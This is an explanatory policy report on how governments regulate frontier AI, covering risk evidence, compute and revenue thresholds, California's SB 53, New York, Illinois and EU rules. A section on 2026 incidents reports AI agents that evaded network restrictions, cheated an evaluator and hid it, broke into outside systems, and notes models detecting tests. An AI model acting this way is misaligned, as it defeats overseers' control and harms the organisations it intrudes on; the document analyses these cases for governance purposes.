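# Government Instruments for Managing Societal Risks from Advanced AI

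## The risks and the legal means available to governments

Governments have a limited set of instruments for managing the dangers of the most capable AI systems. An instrument is any means, legally binding or not, by which a government gets an AI company to do, reveal or stop something. For example, a government can require a company to publish a safety plan. A licensing requirement is much more restrictive, because the company may not act at all without a licence.

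The companies in question are developers, which train AI models. Many more companies build products on those models. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Private firms made 91% of these models. Only a handful of those firms train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers worry most about catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning the chance that a model causes mass casualties or very large damage, either because someone misuses it or because it behaves in ways nobody controls.

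### The risks, observed and forecast

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, is the broadest survey of the evidence. It covers research up to December 2025, and later events have made parts of it out of date.

Cyberattack is the danger with the most real-world evidence. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own using software tools) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This ability then improved quickly. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, models that developers tested in spring 2026 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Using such models, the makers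 of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 a month. Attackers can use the same models to find the same flaws, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more. AI-assisted hacking is therefore an observed risk, while an AI-assisted attack that cripples a country's infrastructure remains a forecast.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes from tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This result does not show whether AI helps a novice make a weapon. Researchers study that question with "uplift studies", which compare how people perform a task with an AI model and with the internet alone. The early studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. A more recent one found substantial help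 from models without safeguards. Researchers mostly have to use harmless stand-in tasks, because a realistic trial might break national security law or a weapons treaty. An attacker would also still have to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out the danger, and Google DeepMind did so after an early-warning alert. In July 2026 the UN panel still listed the size of this risk among the things it could not determine.

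Until incidents between May and July 2026, evidence that models act against their operators' instructions came mostly from laboratories. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into outside companies.

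The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models. The agents also did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout.

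People disagree about what the incident shows. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) blames a failure of corporate oversight, and objects that talk of "loss of control" treats a company's misconduct as a technical puzzle and sidelines liability rules that already work. The UN panel partly agrees. The press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the immediate lesson is that someone neglected basic cybersecurity. But the panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. If carelessness was the only cause, ordinary security duties and the threat of damages should do much to prevent similar incidents. If the panel is right, a careful developer could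 have the same problem, and a government would want instruments that still work when the developer has done its best.

Severe loss of human control is still a forecast, though how far off it looks depends partly on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The summer's events do not meet this definition because people halted the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The agents at OpenAI came much closer to meeting that definition. The panel gives no probability or date for anything worse, and it does not treat the successful shutdown as a sign that people will keep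 control of more capable agents.

Another risk comes from the automation of AI research itself, which is already under way. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a lower bound because models have improved since. Some forecasters next expect a feedback loop in which better models speed up the development of still better ones. That would make control harder and leave governments less time to respond to all the other dangers listed.

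### Why ordinary regulation fits badly

Developers of frontier models know far more about them than regulators do, whereas regulators normally have at least a rough understanding of what they regulate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and no outsider routinely verifies them. Most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow what is going on.

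Companies use their best models internally first, often long before release, and may keep some in-house for good to speed up their own research, according to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A regulator that looks only at products on sale would miss these models. The OpenAI agents were not on the market when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later arranged an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the review was to be brief and to cover a specific set of questions, well short of a full investigation of causes.

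Governments have begun to narrow the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that for its first two years the institute shared the results mainly inside government and with the companies. The public and most other countries therefore learned little from them. Better access would not solve the whole problem, because developers' own knowledge is limited. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so both the company and the government may miss a dangerous ability.

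The speed of AI progress makes this worse. A study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. AISI measured a similar pattern in hacking tasks, with a doubling every few months and recent models ahead of the earlier trend. A US agency commonly takes more than a year to write a rule, so by the time the rule applies, the models it was written for may be two or three generations old.

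Lawsuits are the usual fallback when regulation is slow, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take care to avoid it. This works when injuries are modest, traceable and possible to compensate, none of which is true of a pandemic. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot recall them, even if a court later orders it to. When an AI agent causes harm by itself, the victim may struggle even to show which person or firm was responsible.

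Acting early also carries risks, and Bengio and colleagues give these the same weight as the risks of waiting in what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed, but one that acts sooner may lock in measures that do not work. Early action may also do harm. Attackers and defenders use largely the same methods to find security flaws, so a broad restriction on hacking ability could weaken a country's defences.

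### Four grades of legal authority

A government can put its wishes to a developer with more or less legal force behind them. In ascending order, and in American terms:

- **Voluntary agreement.** A company and a government make it between them, either can walk away, and it binds the company only as far as the company's word does.
- **Executive order.** The president signs it, the same president or a successor can revoke it with another signature, and it binds federal agencies, reaching private companies only through powers that existing law already gives those agencies.
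- **Agency rule.** An agency writes it under powers that a statute has granted, usually after public comment; the agency can repeal it by the same procedure, Congress can override it or a court can strike it down, and it binds whichever companies the statute lets the agency regulate.
- **Statute.** A legislature passes it, only a later statute or a court ruling can undo it, and it binds everyone it names, the government included.

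Other jurisdictions use different terms. A European Union regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is a statute in this sense because the EU's legislature passes it and it binds companies directly.

In practice, a single measure can combine different grades. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on AI security gave federal agencies firm instructions with deadlines of 30 and 60 days, according to Rosen and O'Brien. One instruction was to create a voluntary framework under which developers may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Voluntary requests from a government can still influence developers. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to, and opened it to the public only on July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

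Legally binding instruments are also not always stricter than voluntary ones. A statute may require a company only to publish a document on its website, while a voluntary agreement may give government testers access to a company's unreleased models.

### Four questions to ask of any instrument

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Without such measurements, it is still possible to examine whom each instrument covers, what it requires, who verifies compliance and what happens after a breach. The approval of new medicines in the United States is a familiar example in which all four are clearly defined.

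U.S. drug approval rules cover any company, large or small, that wants to sell a new drug in the country. The duty depends on the product and its intended use, and it begins well before the sale. A company that wants to test the drug on people must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can halt the trial. It is usually clear whether a product is a drug, but deciding which AI models to cover is a large part of regulating them.

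Drug approval requires evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug is safe and does what its label claims. Congress set these requirements in two steps, each after a disaster, and FDA rules supply the detail. A 1938 statute required proof of safety after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 Americans, and amendments in 1962 added proof of effectiveness after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. People now cite this system as a model for AI, but it was built after the harm had occurred, and supporters of early action hope to avoid repeating that sequence.

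*Who verifies?* The FDA does. Here too the regulated firm produces most of the evidence, because it runs and pays for the trials. But the FDA sets the standards for those trials and requires the company to hand over the data, which agency scientists analyse themselves. Inspectors also visit factories and trial sites. The FDA still knows less about a drug than its maker does, but it learns enough to be able to refuse approval. Reviewing AI models would be harder, because a drug can be tested against its stated use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

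Selling an unapproved drug is an offence. The government can have the stock seized, ask a court to stop the sales, or prosecute, without having to show that anyone fell ill. If new evidence turns up against a drug already on sale, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

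## Which models and companies are covered

A law on frontier models must define which models and companies it covers, and a company outside that definition has no obligations under the law, however dangerous its model may be. Lawmakers can base the definition on the amount of computation used to train a model, the size of the company, tests of what the model can do, or an official's decision. Most laws combine at least two of these.

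By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. These aims are sensible, but a test can meet all of them and still cover the wrong models.

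### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

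The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. California's law, usually called SB 53, puts the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. Take a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens:

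C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The numbers are realistic and close to those Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If the developer trains the same model on 5 × 10¹³ tokens instead, C rises to 1.2 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. C is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high and wrongly put the model well over the threshold.

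New York has adopted California's threshold. Governor Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The amendment dropped the cost test, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

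South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely its risks could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. A model must meet these conditions as well as the threshold before the Act's safety duties apply.

### Company size

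SB 53 uses compute to identify a "frontier developer" and revenue to identify a "large frontier developer", which must do more. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but they don't have to publish a safety framework. New York now uses the same revenue threshold, but its original act instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Unlike California, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state doing academic research.

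Revenue is easy to check, but a company can build a dangerous model before it has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without offering a product. If a company like that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California would count it as a frontier developer but not a large one.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different company test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including its security and how it uses models internally, and that the properties of any single model are an unstable trigger for regulation.

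The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, 2026, sorts companies into tiers. The lowest tier is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it on the grounds that tying coverage to research and development investment spares smaller innovators, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

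A company has to pass both tests to enter a tier, so a lab with no revenue would stay at the bottom even if it spent $10 billion. This is odd for a bill whose selling point is that it tracks research spending. The bill still improves on the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, which required more than $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer at all (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Trahan has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted the revised act among three serious frontier AI bills before Congress.

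### Measured capability and official designation

Testing what a model can do would be more direct. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes this approach for hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Those models can then undergo the voluntary government testing that the order sets up.

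The order sets no compute or revenue threshold, so a small model from an obscure company can qualify if it hacks well enough. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so being unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would not qualify a model. The method also scores poorly on California's criteria. A company cannot know the result before it has a model to test, and outsiders cannot check the result because the benchmark is classified. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Test results may also understate a model's abilities if it can detect that it is being tested.

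The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may consider benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of business and other users. California and New York gave no official a comparable power to add a particular model. A developer whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by persuading the Commission that the model is an exception.

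### Hard cases

**Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use.** Developers now do a great deal of training after the model has learned from its initial data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that led to success. SB 53 explicitly counts this computation toward its threshold. Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model above generates new tokens during reinforcement learning and trains on all of them. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, for a total of 3.2 × 10¹². About 20 trillion such tokens would bring the model to the SB 53 threshold. A company could therefore start below the threshold and cross it months later without starting a new model.

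Computation at the time of use does not affect a model's legal status. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. With the same 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, a thousand attempts of a million tokens each take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, a tiny fraction of those used in training, and may be enough to solve a problem the model would otherwise fail. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its training compute would suggest.

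Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at far lower cost. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below every threshold discussed here. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute their own training used. The amended act removed that provision, as Cooley notes, and California never had one. The omission of distilled models seems to me the largest gap in the state definitions.

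In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

**Fine-tuned open-weight models.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and train it further. SB 53 does not exempt the original developer, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

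The position of the company doing the further training is less clear. Suppose it adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model that was trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The total is above California's threshold, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own share counts. Cooley advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York act covers them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if it adds more than a third of the original training compute.

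Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. No compute threshold could plausibly cover a change that small, so any effective duty has to fall on the original developer before it publishes the weights.

**Models used only inside the company.** SB 53 applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so it covers models that are never sold. Large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they deploy it to third parties, and the internal summaries are exempt from California's public records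 law.

New York requires similar summaries, but two law firms describe the act's reach differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act applies to developers who make their models available in New York. Cooley quotes broader wording, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That wording would cover a model that a company runs in a New York data centre only for its own staff.

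The EU AI Act is weaker on models used only inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the Act mostly doesn't cover a model that a company never sells or builds into a product. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues.

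**Foreign developers.** The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. New York's act applies only where there is some connection to the state. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but the state's courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside California.

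If a Chinese company releases a model with open weights and an American cloud company offers it to customers, the cloud company is not a frontier developer under New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the definition excludes companies that only host or build on other people's models. The only company with duties is in China, and it may have no office or assets that a state could reach. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would also have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers.

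### How well compute predicts danger

The thresholds will cover many more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Another projection, cited in a legal briefing on JD Supra, is for around 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Fewer companies than models will be covered, since each large developer trains several models.

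Meanwhile, developers need less compute to reach any given level of ability. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a fixed level of language-modelling performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional and misses increasingly capable ones that fall below it.

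Training compute is an unreliable guide to capability, even among one company's models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it had focused more on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. DeepSeek's R1, built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025, although its training compute was well below the European threshold. The kind of training data also matters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biology models, and a specialised one may not qualify at any size, because the law covers only models designed for general output.

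In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker concluded from evidence of this kind that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds in their current form to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can partly verify it, and large training runs still tend to produce more capable models. They recommend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and advise against using it to decide what safeguards a model needs.

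The defence is persuasive when a harmless model crosses the threshold and its developer only has to notify an agency or publish a document, because the mistake then imposes little burden. The burden would be heavy if the developer had to wait for a licence. But a filter does nothing about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, so governments need a second way to cover them, such as the Commission's power to designate such models.

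Governments can also update the threshold, though some have made this difficult. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's technology department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Under a 2025 bill in Congress, the energy secretary could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allowed officials only to raise the threshold, even though it directed them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it.

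Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that rises with the largest training run. A law covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and a model capable of helping with a biological weapon would no longer be covered once someone else had trained a model with much more compute.

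## Published safety plans and model reports

These laws mostly require the companies they cover to produce documents. The main one is the safety framework, a developer's plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. A framework might state, for example, that if a model can give a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, the company will withhold it until its safeguards have withstood a month of attempts to bypass them. Developers began publishing such plans voluntarily in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American companies promised governments that they would follow their plans, but a company that broke its promise risked only embarrassment. California was the first US state to add a penalty.

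### The plan and the model report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerously capable, which safeguards then apply, and how it reviews those decisions and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also cover its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the internal management meant to ensure that it carries out these processes.

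The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. A model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however much damage results, which is odd because criminals already use AI for hacking.

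The act sets no standard for the plan's quality. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill that developers only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could write that it does not use outside assessors and still comply.

A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a report on it no later than the release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Because the law requires only summaries, a reader may learn that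 a model passed a test of weapons knowledge without seeing the questions or the score that would have counted as a failure.

The report can be part of a longer document, such as the system cards or model cards that developers were already publishing. These cards also cover ordinary product risks. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, has a section on keeping the model from destroying data.

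Much depends on what counts as a substantial modification, and each large developer's framework explains how it decides. A case at Google shows how much discretion this leaves. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

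OpenAI did not have to publish a report on the models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still internal, and SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the hack, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation, though it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

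### Changing, breaking and redacting the plan

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, so it could apparently adopt a laxer version, release a model under it the next day, and tell the public a few weeks later.

A company may not depart from the plan it has in place, or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exemption does not extend to the duty to follow the plan. A company that honestly misreads its own plan can therefore still be in breach. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers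 only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish its model report faces no fine under the act.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Some redactions are necessary, because a full account of how a company tests for bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a bioweapon, and a detailed security plan would help a thief. But "trade secrets" can cover a great deal, since AI companies guard their training methods closely. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. The act does not give any agency routine access to that text, so the attorney general would first need a reason to ask for it.

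Analysts disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports this objection, since it creates no inspectors. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 in response to opposition to the bill, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

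### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of SB 53 nearly word for word. The original act would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment replaced that ban with disclosure requirements.

Some of the changes in wording could still matter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. No court has said how much detail New York's wording requires. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to run the law and write rules. The office may add publication requirements and could, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks.

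Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement with this office, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The act does not give the office the power to reject a company because its models are dangerous.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, including the requirement for a disclosure statement like New York's, which companies must renew every year. Companies must publish and follow a framework starting a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must provide the risk summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format, which should make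 it easier to compare companies. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028, and auditors can see the unredacted documents.

The Illinois clause on model reports has no later start date, so it presumably applies from January 2027. Yet it requires large developers to summarise assessments made under their frameworks, which Illinois will not require until 2028. This should cause little trouble in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California. For the same reason, New York and Illinois are unlikely to prompt many new plans. They can add detail, and New York also adds a regulator with rule-making power, while Illinois adds an outside reviewer.

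### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act has required companies to document their general-purpose models since August 2025. A company must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. The company must also inform businesses that build on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft.

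The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to show the Commission that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed when the duties began.

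The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is much more prescriptive than SB 53. Signatories must consider four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must define measurable tiers of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must defend that decision to the AI Office.

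The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company adopting it. It also receives a report on each model, normally before the model reaches the European market. In this report, the company must justify releasing the model and, for each evaluation, provide the results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can therefore judge for themselves whether a test was any good, which readers of a Californian summary cannot do.

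Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. They must publish summaries of the two documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. European officials therefore see far more than Californian officials do. European citizens would see less than Californians if the American companies did not already publish their frameworks to comply with California's rules. The AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026.

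### What companies have disclosed so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic measure of what AI companies reveal. The third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and what happens once people use it. If a company did not submit information about itself, the researchers searched for what was public.

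The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies between editions. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14. The index is a poor guide to compliance with SB 53 because companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models, none of which the law requires them to reveal. The researchers also scored the companies before the law took effect, so the figures are best read as a baseline.

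No comprehensive study of compliance with SB 53 seems to have appeared in the law's first eleven months. The available evidence consists of individual cases, many collected by the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article. The group is a party to the main dispute, so its account may not be impartial.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

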